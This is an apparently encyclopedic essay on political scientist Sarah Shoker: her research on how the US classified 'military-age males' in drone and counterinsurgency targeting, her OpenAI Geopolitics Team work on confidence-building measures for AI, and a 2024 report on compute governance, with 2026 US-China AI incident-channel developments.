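# Sarah Shoker on geopolitics, military AI and compute governance

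## 2018 to 2021: How the United States classified men and boys in its drone wars

Sarah Shoker is a political scientist who studied how the United States distinguished civilians from fighters in its counterinsurgency and drone campaigns. She then led the Geopolitics Team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for about three years. Her work matters because she has approached the same problem both as a scholar of how armed forces choose targets and as an employee of a company whose AI models armed forces want to use.

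Shoker earned her first two degrees at the University of Saskatchewan, where she wrote her master's thesis on why men and women joined the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka. In 2018 she completed a doctorate at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, with the dissertation *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Waterloo and turned the dissertation into a book, *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2020). She joined OpenAI in 2021.

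Both works concern the term "military-age male", which in American military usage means any boy or man of about sixteen or over, including civilians. Shoker is careful to distinguish the term from "combatant". Still, it marked men and boys for different treatment in war zones and affected how officials counted them after their deaths.

### The law and the puzzle

The principle of distinction in the laws of war divides people in a conflict into combatants, whom the enemy may attack, and civilians, whom it may not. A civilian is anyone who is not a combatant, regardless of sex or age. Under Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that the United States signed but never ratified, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

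Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, a phrase that treaty law leaves largely undefined. Commanders may also legally cause civilian deaths that they foresee, as long as they do not target civilians and the deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain they expect. The calculation before a strike therefore depends partly on whom the commander considers a civilian.

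Shoker began from a contradiction in American practice. By 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps had rebuilt their counterinsurgency doctrine around the idea that whoever won over the civilian population would win the war. According to an introduction to the new field manual, civilian deaths create "an extended family of enemies". Yet American forces in the same wars detained, scanned and confined male civilians in large numbers. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the Obama administration was leaving military-age males out of its collateral damage count, the official tally of civilians killed in military operations. Shoker asked why a government that needed the goodwill of these populations would give less protection to the male half of them.

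Shoker disputes the explanation that officials cheated to get a low count of civilian deaths, which she calls the "PR defense." She argues that an administration that only wanted a smaller figure could have left women out of the count too. She also notes that the administration never advertised the rule, which reporters uncovered. The label circulated almost entirely inside the security agencies, where people used it to manage living people as well as to count deaths.

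The second reply is better. Few people would have believed a count that treated dead women as fighters, so an official who wanted to deceive the public might have counted only men that way anyway. Shoker responds that this concedes her point, because ideas about gender then explain what the public would accept. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out the publicity motive alongside her explanation.

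Shoker's own explanation is that American officials took the law seriously and worked through it. About 350 lawyers deployed with allied troops in the 1991 Gulf War, and more than 2,200 military lawyers went to Iraq in the war that began in 2003. The law required them to distinguish civilians from fighters but gave them no method for doing so when the fighters dressed as civilians.

### From a missing uniform to a category

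Soldiers normally tell combatants from civilians by their uniforms. Insurgents don't wear one, so a soldier at a checkpoint or an analyst watching a screen needs another visible sign. Up close, they can use sex and approximate age. Age is much harder to judge from the air, but veterans told Shoker that after enough hours of drone video they could tell men from women by their gait, even when men wore women's clothes. Using these signs seemed reasonable because of an old assumption that men make war and women do not, which Shoker, drawing on the political theorist Helen Kinsella, traces back to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. Once this category of men and boys existed, people used it to decide whom to watch and stop, then whom to attack, and finally how to record the dead.

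The U.S. military used the label "military-age male" in Vietnam, before the wars that followed September 11, 2001. Colin Powell, later Secretary of State, recalled in his autobiography that American helicopter crews there would fire in front of a peasant who looked suspicious. If he moved, they took the movement as a sign of hostile intent and fired at him.

Under George W. Bush, much of the use of the "military-age male" category was in ground operations. When American forces evacuated the Iraqi city of Fallujah before an assault, they let women and children leave but not men between 16 and 55. North of Baghdad, a division under General Ray Odierno rounded up thousands of men in the hope of catching a few insurgents. Evidence from a military hearing suggests that at least one platoon had orders to kill all military-age males who were not actively surrendering.

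Late in 2005, commanders in Iraq changed the rules of engagement so that soldiers identified enemies by conduct, meaning a hostile act or hostile intent, instead of by status, such as membership of Saddam Hussein's forces. Military lawyers credited the change with reducing civilian deaths. Shoker does not dispute this, but she points out that "hostile intent" is a prediction, and that soldiers made it more readily about men. A veteran she calls Alex would not have raised a rifle at a child who ran up, but would have at a man who ignored a shouted order to stop. Alex also told her that the label "military-age male" carried no militant meaning and was used over the radio simply to describe who was in a vehicle.

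Surveillance also singled out men. The US Army held biometric data on more than 800,000 Afghans, and in violent areas patrols sometimes called all the men of a village out of their homes to scan their eyes and fingerprints. A reporter for *The Guardian* watched a scanner display a steadily rising percentage chance that a goatherd was on a watch list. The figure never reached 100, but the soldiers took him away for interrogation.

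Army modellers tried to put such suspicions into a simulation of civilian opinion using Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities as new evidence comes in. In their worked example, the military-age male was a civilian who believed that the government owed him a job with honour and power, and that violence was acceptable. Shoker does not dispute the mathematics, but she points out that analysts had to supply those beliefs before the model could calculate anything.

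Barack Obama withdrew troops from Iraq and Afghanistan and relied more on drones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London counted 57 strikes under Bush and 563 under Obama. Many scholars treated this shift as a break with counterinsurgency. Shoker sees continuity because, in both counterinsurgency and drone warfare, the United States tried to pick insurgents out of a population and used people's sex to do so.

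Her earliest drone case is from November 2002, under the Bush administration. The CIA was following the al-Qaeda planner Abu Ali al-Harithi in Yemen when his party split up, with the men in one vehicle and the women in another. The CIA destroyed the men's vehicle and killed all six people in it. An official later said the agency would have held its fire if the women had been in the same car as the men. Leon Panetta, a CIA director under Obama, described much the same practice, saying the agency normally did not take a shot when women and children were in it.

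Boys were harder to classify. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of Afghans in Uruzgan province before an attack that killed between 15 and 23 civilians. When investigators later questioned the personnel, one said an adolescent was a child and therefore not hostile. Another, the analyst chiefly responsible for screening the video, defined adolescents as seven to thirteen years old and considered them dangerous in a war. During the operation, the drone's pilot had reasoned that a child helping a military-age male was guilty.

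Shoker worked from manuals, official reports and journalism, and she interviewed six veterans, mostly people who had already spoken publicly and others whom they introduced. Most were critics of the operations they had served in. She checked their accounts against published ones and found no factual contradictions. But several did not know why the government left military-age males out of the count. Only one, whom she calls Kris, could answer directly, recalling a commander who said that in some cultures a boy becomes a man at around twelve, when he receives a rifle and leaves the company of women. Such testimony is good evidence of how a drone crew learned to think, but weak evidence of what officials in Washington had in mind.

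### Counting the dead

AOAV's *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes*, an article from the British charity Action on Armed Violence, quotes a 2012 newspaper report on the method. According to several administration officials, it in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants "unless there is explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". Shoker often leaves out this exception and says that the administration excluded all such men. The exception may not have helped many people in practice. A drone veteran told her that nobody was on the ground counting bodies and that the military considered local sources unreliable.

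Shoker acknowledges in the book that officials denied automatically assuming that military-age males were combatants. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in July 2016, when it released the government's first overall casualty figures, that men of military age could be non-combatants and that the government did not deem every such man near a target to be a fighter.

Shoker compares the government's figures with the Bureau's. Both cover strikes from 2009 to 2015 in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, outside what the government called areas of active hostilities. The last row below is the difference between the other two.

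| | US government | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
|---|---|---|
| Total killed (minimum) | 2,436 | 2,753 |
| Civilians killed | 64 to 116 | 380 to 801 |
| Minimum total less minimum civilians | 2,372 | 2,373 |

Based on the lower figures, about one in 38 of the dead was a civilian by the government's count and about one in seven by the Bureau's. Shoker attributes the gap to different definitions of a civilian. The government and the Bureau roughly agreed on how many people had died, but the Bureau counted unarmed men and boys as civilians, and she inferred that the government had counted many of them as combatants.

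The last row complicates that inference. The Bureau's minimum total is 317 higher than the government's, and its minimum for civilians is 316 higher. At the low end, the entire gap could consist of deaths that the Bureau recorded and the government missed or rejected, even if the two agreed on how to classify everyone they both counted. Differences in how they classified the same deaths could also produce these figures. The upper estimates for civilians differ by 685, but they don't resolve the question either, because there are no upper totals to compare them with.

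The figures also do not break down the dead by sex or age, so they cannot show that the disputed civilians were men and boys. The closest evidence is the Bureau's effort to name people killed in Pakistan between 2004 and 2016. AOAV gives 732 names, including 607 men, three women and 101 children. The large majority of men fits Shoker's account, but it would also be expected if the strikes mostly hit militants or if local reports seldom named dead women.

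In the July 2016 statement, the intelligence office explained the gap by arguing that officials had information, gathered before and after strikes, that outside groups lacked. They might know that a man the press called a civilian belonged to an armed group. The office added that terrorist organisations and others spread false reports through local media that some outside tallies relied on. These claims may be true, but outsiders could check almost none of them because the underlying intelligence stayed secret. If analysts did start by presuming that a man was a fighter, their files would rarely contain proof that he was not.

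A list of strikes, with the names of the dead and the reason for each classification, would do much to settle the question. The 2016 release contained only totals, and in March 2019 President Trump revoked the requirement to publish even those each year. The comparison does show how much can depend on the definition of "civilian". The claim that the government used sex and age to decide who counted as one depends much more on the officials who spoke to *The New York Times* than on the arithmetic. Shoker returned to the drone count years later as an example of stretching the law.

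### Signature strikes and too much video

In a signature strike, the attackers choose people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing their identities, whereas in a "personality strike" they know whom they are trying to kill. Signature strikes began under Bush, and one of his officials described the test as a "reasonable man" standard, which allowed the attackers to hit a target if doing so seemed reasonable. The government never published the list of behaviours that made somebody a target.

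Shoker used her interviews to reconstruct part of the classification process. In rural areas, crews believed that women did not go outside, so they assumed that anyone they saw outdoors was a man. Farmers working their fields at night looked normal to crews in summer but suspicious in winter. Being close to a suspect or carrying a gun also counted against a man, even though many civilians in the country carried guns for protection.

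Kris described a first missile strike on a group of men near a firefight. Others on the network had confirmed that the men were armed, but Kris thought the weapons could have been sticks. Kris also recalled that crews could fire if they were more than 45 percent sure that the targets were not civilians, but was unsure of the exact number. If that figure is roughly right, crews could attack people they judged more likely than not to be civilians. Obama's 2013 policy for strikes outside active war zones was far stricter on paper, requiring near certainty that no non-combatant would be harmed. But that safeguard also depends on whom officials recognise as a non-combatant.

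Defenders of drones reply that the alternative is worse, and Shoker accepts that most research finds fewer civilian deaths from drones than from conventional air strikes. Supporters attribute this to the drone's ability to circle for hours and watch, while Shoker attributes it to the smaller warhead, which kills fewer people whether or not the crew has identified them correctly.

Shoker's "precision rate" of 3.45 percent, however, should be treated with caution. She derives it from a finding that, by November 2014, 1,147 people had died in the killing of 41 militants. The rate treats everybody outside the 41 as a mistake, although some of the others may well have been fighters. The lack of an identification does not establish whether a man was a civilian or a combatant.

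Watching people for patterns in their behavior produced far more video than analysts could study. In 2009 alone the US Air Force collected about 24 years' worth of footage. One later sensor, ARGUS-IS, could record about 6,000 terabytes a day. Between 2002 and 2012 the Air Force's number of surveillance platforms grew by an estimated 300 percent, and it hired private contractors to fill some of the resulting staff shortage. Analysts spent most of their time looking at people doing nothing of military interest. Wider sensors made it harder to choose what to watch, because an analyst who had once looked at a building or two now had a whole city on the screen.

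Commentators began to call human analysts the bottleneck in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and proposed automation as the remedy. In a 2016 report for the Air Force, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, distinguished software that helps an analyst search and tag images from software that would complete the analysis alone. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into its operations.

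Shoker thought this diagnosis left out what the people in the system were doing. According to the Air Force, it took 168 people to keep one Predator flying for 24 hours, and one veteran preferred to call drones "hypermanned". As well as passing information along, these people decided what counted as suspicious, using ideas about how men and women in Muslim countries behave. Planners at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, wanted algorithms to establish what was normal and flag departures from it. Shoker asked whether such a program would also learn that women do not go outside.

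### Her argument about automated targeting

Shoker's closest example of a working system was SKYNET, a National Security Agency program that analysed mobile phone use in Pakistan. It scored each user on about 80 properties, such as travel and contacts, and classed those above a threshold as suspected terrorists. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, received the highest score among people who travelled between Peshawar and Lahore. His job involved interviewing insurgents, so his movements resembled theirs. The case shows how a program can mistake a civilian for a fighter, but not that the program was biased against men. Shoker also offers no evidence that a SKYNET score led to a strike.

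Shoker took her example of discrimination from the American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that a program for predicting reoffending, made by the company Northpointe, was biased against black defendants, although none of its 137 questions was about race. Northpointe disputed the finding. Shoker concluded that a program's results can still reflect a category its designers left out of the inputs, because other facts act as proxies for it. In a drone war, going outdoors or gathering in a group could be a proxy for being a man.

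Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, had argued that human soldiers often break the laws of war and struggle to identify targets in confusing conditions, so even an imperfect autonomous weapons system might do better. Such a system can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates it. Shoker answered that the harm she had documented came mostly from people who followed procedure. The Geneva Conventions contain no category of military-age males, so engineers who built a machine to obey them would still have to specify what a combatant looks like, and the obvious source would be existing military practice. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but she noted that it concentrated on malfunctions and did not discuss the criteria for choosing a target.

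This argument is a strong reply to the claim that a law-abiding machine would protect civilians by default. It is weaker against automation itself, because an inspector might be able to test a program for bias against men and correct it, which is difficult to do with a crew's hunches. The inspector would need access to the program, however, and Shoker expected secrecy and proprietary code to obstruct that.

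In the dissertation, Shoker explains the classification mainly by gender, while noting that the official label hides race and religion. In the book, Shoker names religion and race alongside gender and age as sources of bias, and in the concluding chapters connects algorithmic discrimination with the misidentification of civilians as combatants. A chapter that had called military-age males a "technocratic category" calls them a "visual identifier" in the 2021 paperback, a term that fits image-recognition software fairly well.

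In 2018 this was still a forecast, and Shoker admitted that nobody could say with certainty which behaviours an automated system would treat as risky. She sided with those who wanted to stop the development of autonomous weapons, but she thought that campaigners who warned of an existential threat were overlooking the routine use of risk scores, which could weaken civilian protection without anybody openly abandoning it. At a minimum, she demanded that governments include men and boys when they count dead civilians. She looked to the courts to achieve this, because years of legal pressure from the American Civil Liberties Union had helped make the 2016 drone guidelines public.

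## 2021 to 2023: OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and measures to prevent accidental conflict

When Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, the company prohibited all military use of its models, a rule it changed in 2024. She later led its Geopolitics Team, which studied how AI might affect relations between states. Husanjot Chahal, a researcher on the team, said it was part of a larger policy research group and both advised OpenAI and wrote for people outside the company.

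According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, a new team member would study how AI affected international stability and humanitarian goals and look for ways to encourage countries to cooperate. OpenAI suggested asking how governments and other political actors would anticipate and react to its work, which confidence-building measures might encourage trust between them, and what lessons non-proliferation agreements held for monitoring advanced AI.

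In a later job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, OpenAI said the team was also working on global health, the risks of AI in defence and tools to help verify non-proliferation treaties. It credited the team with making OpenAI the first AI lab to test its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Recruiting material like this is good evidence of what the team wanted to do, but not of how often OpenAI's leaders took its advice.

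The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Shoker among four people responsible for "acceleration forecasting", which meant estimating whether the release of GPT-4 would speed up a race to build AI. Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would both reduce that effect. OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4 would probably affect relations between countries by raising demand for competing products abroad. The company called its forecasting method experimental.

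The credits list Shoker alone for red teaming on non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security. Red teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful results out of a model. Testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same weapons-related questions, and found that GPT-4 could save several hours of research. OpenAI judged that access to the model alone was not enough to build such a weapon, partly because many answers were vague or wrong.

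In August 2023 Shoker discussed military AI on *Artificial Intelligence in defence, diplomacy, and decision-making*, a podcast from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. She and the host thought AI could help with prediction and foreign policy decisions, but they wanted it to complement human reasoning rather than replace it. They also called for international rules on the responsible use of AI.

### The workshop and its argument for voluntary measures

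The team's main publication from these years was *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). It came out in August 2023 and reported the results of a workshop the team held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society took part, and some chose to remain anonymous.

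Shoker is the first of the 23 named authors, ahead of Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley lab. Ten worked for AI companies, five of them for OpenAI and the others for Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The authors state that their claims do not represent their employers' views. Shoker did much of the writing and set the paper's direction, but a reader cannot safely assume that any particular claim is hers. None of the named authors listed an affiliation with a government or with a Chinese or Russian institution, which is a weakness in a paper about what rival states might accept.

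A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes rivals more predictable to each other and lowers the risk of a conflict that neither wants. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, and states invited foreign observers to watch military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack. Workshop participants looked for similar measures for foundation models. These AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are trained on vast amounts of data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks.

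Shoker and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could lead to a crisis, using definitions from the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and make a tense situation worse. Unintentional conflict happens when states cannot be sure how an algorithm will behave and so struggle to signal their intentions to each other. In this last case, the software may work as designed, but the danger comes from how the other side interprets its behavior.

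The authors prefer voluntary measures partly because the existing treaty talks were narrow. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers weapons, and a language model that summarises intelligence reports or writes a false news story isn't obviously a weapon. Developers also often discover what a foundation model can do only after training it, so a treaty could be out of date before anyone signed it. Voluntary measures need fewer negotiating parties, and governments can start small and add detail later. States that don't want to stake their credibility on a treaty may still agree to try a voluntary measure.

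They also argue that research into a model's performance is separate from research into its safety, so rivals could share safety work without giving away what makes their models powerful. This is only partly convincing, because later in the paper they describe red teaming of foundation models as often being a search for capabilities. A government that shares the results of such tests therefore reveals something about what its models can do, which is the information states are most reluctant to give up.

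The authors acknowledge that these measures are easy for states to discard, and they see this as part of the appeal. But a government can therefore abandon one in a crisis, when it matters most. Confidence-building measures are also useful only where neither side wants to fight. The authors say that misperception played a prominent part in causing both world wars, but a hotline would have done little to stop a government that had already decided to invade its neighbours.

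### Iran Air Flight 655

Shoker and colleagues' main historical example is from 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most sophisticated anti-aircraft system. In their account, Aegis first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. It later identified the plane correctly, but the operators kept to the first identification. The commander of another American ship, the USS Sides, had worked out that the plane was civilian. He assumed that Aegis was more likely to be right than he was and did not share his assessment with the Vincennes.

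The authors see the same problems in today's human-machine teams, in which people and automated systems make decisions together. People trust the system too much and hesitate to contest it. They also expect an attack from a country they already consider hostile, and pick out evidence that fits this expectation.

The US military's investigation, which the paper cites, supports only part of this account. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing, although crew members had reported it descending. The investigators suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. If so, the crew of the Vincennes misread a system that was largely correct, and the clearest case of overtrust is the commander of the Sides. Too much trust in the computer is therefore not an adequate summary of the incident,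 but the example still shows how hard it is to assign responsibility in a human-machine team.

It is also an awkward example for the remedies that follow. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes, and the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations, so no call between governments could realistically have stopped the missiles. A hotline might have helped afterwards, when Iran had to judge whether the attack was deliberate. The authors expect AI to make targeting faster still, which would leave even less time for such a call. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* (2026), Shoker wrote that militaries were still developing tests to reduce over-reliance in human-AI teams.

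### Hotlines and incident sharing

A hotline for AI incidents would let one government ask another who or what had caused a threatening action. If a drone crossed a border, for instance, the caller could find out whether a commander had ordered it or software had failed. Governments could also use the line before an incident to explain which actions they would not tolerate.

A hotline doesn't help if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and her colleagues report several explanations researchers gave at the time. Some said that the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage and thought that measures like hotlines made brazen behaviour seem normal. Another said that Chinese officers feared being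 blamed for a mistake or bringing bad news to their superiors. Shoker and her colleagues conclude that a hotline may work only if both sides already share some beliefs about the risks of AI and the value of talking. They add that a third military power might have reasons to exploit a hotline between the other two.

Incident sharing would provide some of the evidence for those shared beliefs. Airlines and hospitals already report near misses so that others can avoid them. The authors describe a military case in which this would have been useful. New touchscreen controls confused the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain and contributed to a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. Public databases of AI incidents existed by 2023, but they consisted mostly of press reports. Workshop participants proposed a similar database for international security that might focus on unusual weaknesses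 and unexpected behaviour in foundation models.

Participants couldn't settle what would count as an incident. The term could cover both the discovery that a model can design a biochemical weapon and the use of a model to spread disinformation. They also did not know why a company or government would report its own failures, or how anyone could check the reports without exposing trade secrets and users' data. Other industries handle some of these problems with anonymous data, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties. A permanent body could collect the reports, much as national computer emergency teams do for cyberattacks, but it would need funding and staff.

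### System cards, watermarks and published procedures

A system card is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming. It lets outsiders learn about a system without access to the model. Shoker and colleagues wanted cards for military systems to cover over-reliance and other problems in how people interact with machines, because observers would need this information to interpret an accident. They cite the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapons system used in Libya. The description caused a dispute that outsiders had no good way to resolve.

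The authors point out that many cards were on code-sharing websites that policymakers rarely visit, and were written in language they might not understand. Cards are also difficult to verify. They often describe the base model, but the public gets a version the company has trained further for safety, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. A rival state might also deliberately exaggerate or understate what its model can do. The authors therefore wanted joint red teaming to support the cards.

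Some participants also warned that too much accurate information can be dangerous. States often hold back from military action because they distrust their own intelligence. If machine learning made submarines easy to detect, countries that rely on hidden ones to retaliate against a nuclear attack could lose that deterrent. The authors still thought that accurate information generally makes conflict less likely.

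Provenance and watermarks address a different confusion, over whether a recording is real. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The authors expected worse, including fakes that could hold a conversation and sets of false clips released between real events to create an invented history. Provenance methods attach a record of a file's origin and edits, and cryptography can protect that record. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image or text itself, and it is easier to remove. Compressing an image can destroy some watermarks, and paraphrasing can remove one from text. Forgers can also add a watermark to a genuine recording to make it look fake.

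Small developers may lack the money for provenance methods, and larger ones may worry about annoying customers. Many states also have a reason to avoid them, because they value tools that leave others unsure who acted. The authors' most practical suggestion is for governments to commit, even alone, to using provenance methods in their own diplomatic and security work. This could help other governments recognise a genuine statement, though it wouldn't solve the hardest part of the problem, which is exposing forgers who refuse to label their fakes.

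The paper also describes a measure that is not on its main list, publishing procedures instead of facts about particular systems. A government could disclose how it tests military AI, what minimum standard a system must meet, or who has to approve its use. The authors considered the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons a partial example. Publishing procedures would reveal much less than a system card, so armed forces may accept it more easily, but outsiders would still have to trust that officials follow the procedures.

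Formal verification would go further, with inspections or monitoring like those used in arms treaties. The authors note that governments had concentrated on restricting chips, and doubt that this would be enough to prevent misuse.

### Red teaming, exercises and shared datasets

In joint red teaming, people from different organisations or countries would test a model together. One precedent the authors had in mind was DEF CON, a hacker convention where several American AI companies were about to open their models to public testing in August 2023. The other was Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Red teaming a language model requires little knowledge of machine learning, so diplomats and officials could take part and see the risks for themselves.

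In a table-top exercise, participants work through an imagined crisis. Each side learns how the other would respond, and they may discover dangers nobody had considered. Rival countries could begin with unofficial meetings between experts. Shoker and colleagues suggested that NATO's centre could add foundation models to its exercise and that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) could host a red-teaming event linked to the talks on autonomous weapons. They admit that even a simulation is hard to organise where trust is low. The precedents, a NATO exercise and an event for American companies, are of little help in judging whether Chinese and American officials would test a model together.

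Dataset and evaluation sharing is mainly a measure for companies. Labs would exchange examples of dangerous requests, such as questions about making chemical weapons, and use them to train and test their models' refusals. Small labs that could not afford to hire outside experts would benefit most.

American export rules restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information with foreigners. The authors say many labs therefore test only with uncontrolled information, so the tests may miss some of the most sensitive material. Refusals also cover only the dangers people have already found, so they would not stop a model from revealing a harmful compound that no one knew about. The authors recommended starting early with public information, while the risks of sharing were still fairly low.

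They also described larger obstacles. Diplomats may not know what companies in their own country have built. Two of the workshop's groups independently suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, an analogy the authors called potentially problematic. One proposal was to give states access to testing facilities and data if they accept monitoring, but the authors noted that this might not tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty of data. A month later, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) acknowledged in a summary of the paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, that all six groups of measures still needed timetables and people with the authority to run them.

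### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The US and China took up a hotline and incident sharing in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

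After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*, reported that Sasha Baker, an OpenAI executive, called communication between the countries a "starting place".

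Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the next round of talks was still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to justify a warning, a question that participants in the 2023 workshop had left open.

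Finance and trade officials, not generals, negotiated this arrangement, which may have made it easier to agree. But the Chinese military refused the call in 2023, and nothing in the announcements obliges it to answer the next one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, where one of the 2023 authors worked, argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. There is no sign that the workshop led to the channel. Other researchers had proposed similar measures before 2023, as the 2023 authors acknowledged.

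The United Nations has developed some of the wider exchanges that the authors called for. A scientific panel of 40 experts published its first report on AI on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for a global dialogue on governing it, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). If governments accept the panel's findings, they could gain some of the common understanding of risk that a hotline depends on. UNIDIR runs an online portal that makes countries' AI policies easier to compare, which is close to the idea of publishing procedures.

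The UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Governments began discussing them in Geneva in 2014, under the convention on conventional weapons, and a formal group of experts first met in 2017. In 2023 governments asked the group to formulate elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty.

This slow pace supports the 2023 argument against waiting for treaties. But voluntary measures have not been especially quick either, since Washington and Beijing took three years after the workshop just to announce a channel. The two approaches may also turn out to be more alike than the authors expected. If the Geneva talks produce a non-binding text, it will work much like a confidence-building measure, and its value will depend on whether armed forces choose to follow it.

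## 2024: The report on governing AI through computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Shoker co-authored, came out six months after the workshop proceedings and considers a firmer kind of control. It examines "compute governance", the ways governments could monitor, steer or restrict AI by controlling compute, or just by knowing who has it. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models.

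Shoker is listed thirteenth of 19 authors, in roughly descending order of contribution, and is not one of the eight primary authors. According to a note on the first page, being an author does not imply agreement with every claim. The authors also say they differ significantly over which of the policies they describe, if any, would be desirable. An appendix comparing chips with uranium is close to her team's work on non-proliferation, but the report does not identify its writer. The arguments are therefore the group's and only weak evidence of Shoker's own views.

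### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI model. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a published algorithm, but a chip is a physical object, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute the easiest of the three to govern. It is also worth governing, because developers of notable models had doubled the compute they used for training about every six months since 2010.

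Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Amazon had announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images reveal most buildings of this kind, although a government could put one underground. The images can't show which models are running inside.

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. The report contrasts this with the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

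Compute is also easy to measure, unlike the talent of a research team. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 30 percent of that speed, a run at the threshold would take about 94 million chip-hours, or a little over six months on Amazon's cluster. The authors say that renting this much compute would cost at least $100 million, but their own assumptions, which include a price of $5.60 per chip-hour, give more than $500 million. The lower figure is about right for GPT-4, which took an estimated fifth as many operations.

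Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main kind used for AI. A government with influence over one of these companies can therefore affect the supply to everyone else. The report acknowledges that this could change, partly because cutting China off gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

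### What governments could do with compute

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes three uses of compute: finding out who is developing advanced AI (visibility), influencing who gets to build it (allocation) and making developers follow rules (enforcement).

The report's most practical proposal for visibility is mandatory reporting of large training runs. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A government could require them to check the identity of large customers and report very heavy use. Developers would report their own training runs, so officials could compare the two sets of reports.

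Biden's order went part of the way by requiring American companies to tell the government about training runs above the threshold and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" warns that a regulator holding all this information would be an unusually attractive target for spies.

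Governments can allocate compute simply by paying for chips. The National AI Research Resource, an American programme, was meant to give academics and others compute they could not otherwise afford. The authors suggest that governments favour projects such as cyber defence, so that protective technologies arrive before the dangers they protect against. Governments might also require recipients to publish the tools they build. But chips help an institution little if it lacks skilled staff, and the authors note that poorly supervised public funding has supported risky research in other fields.

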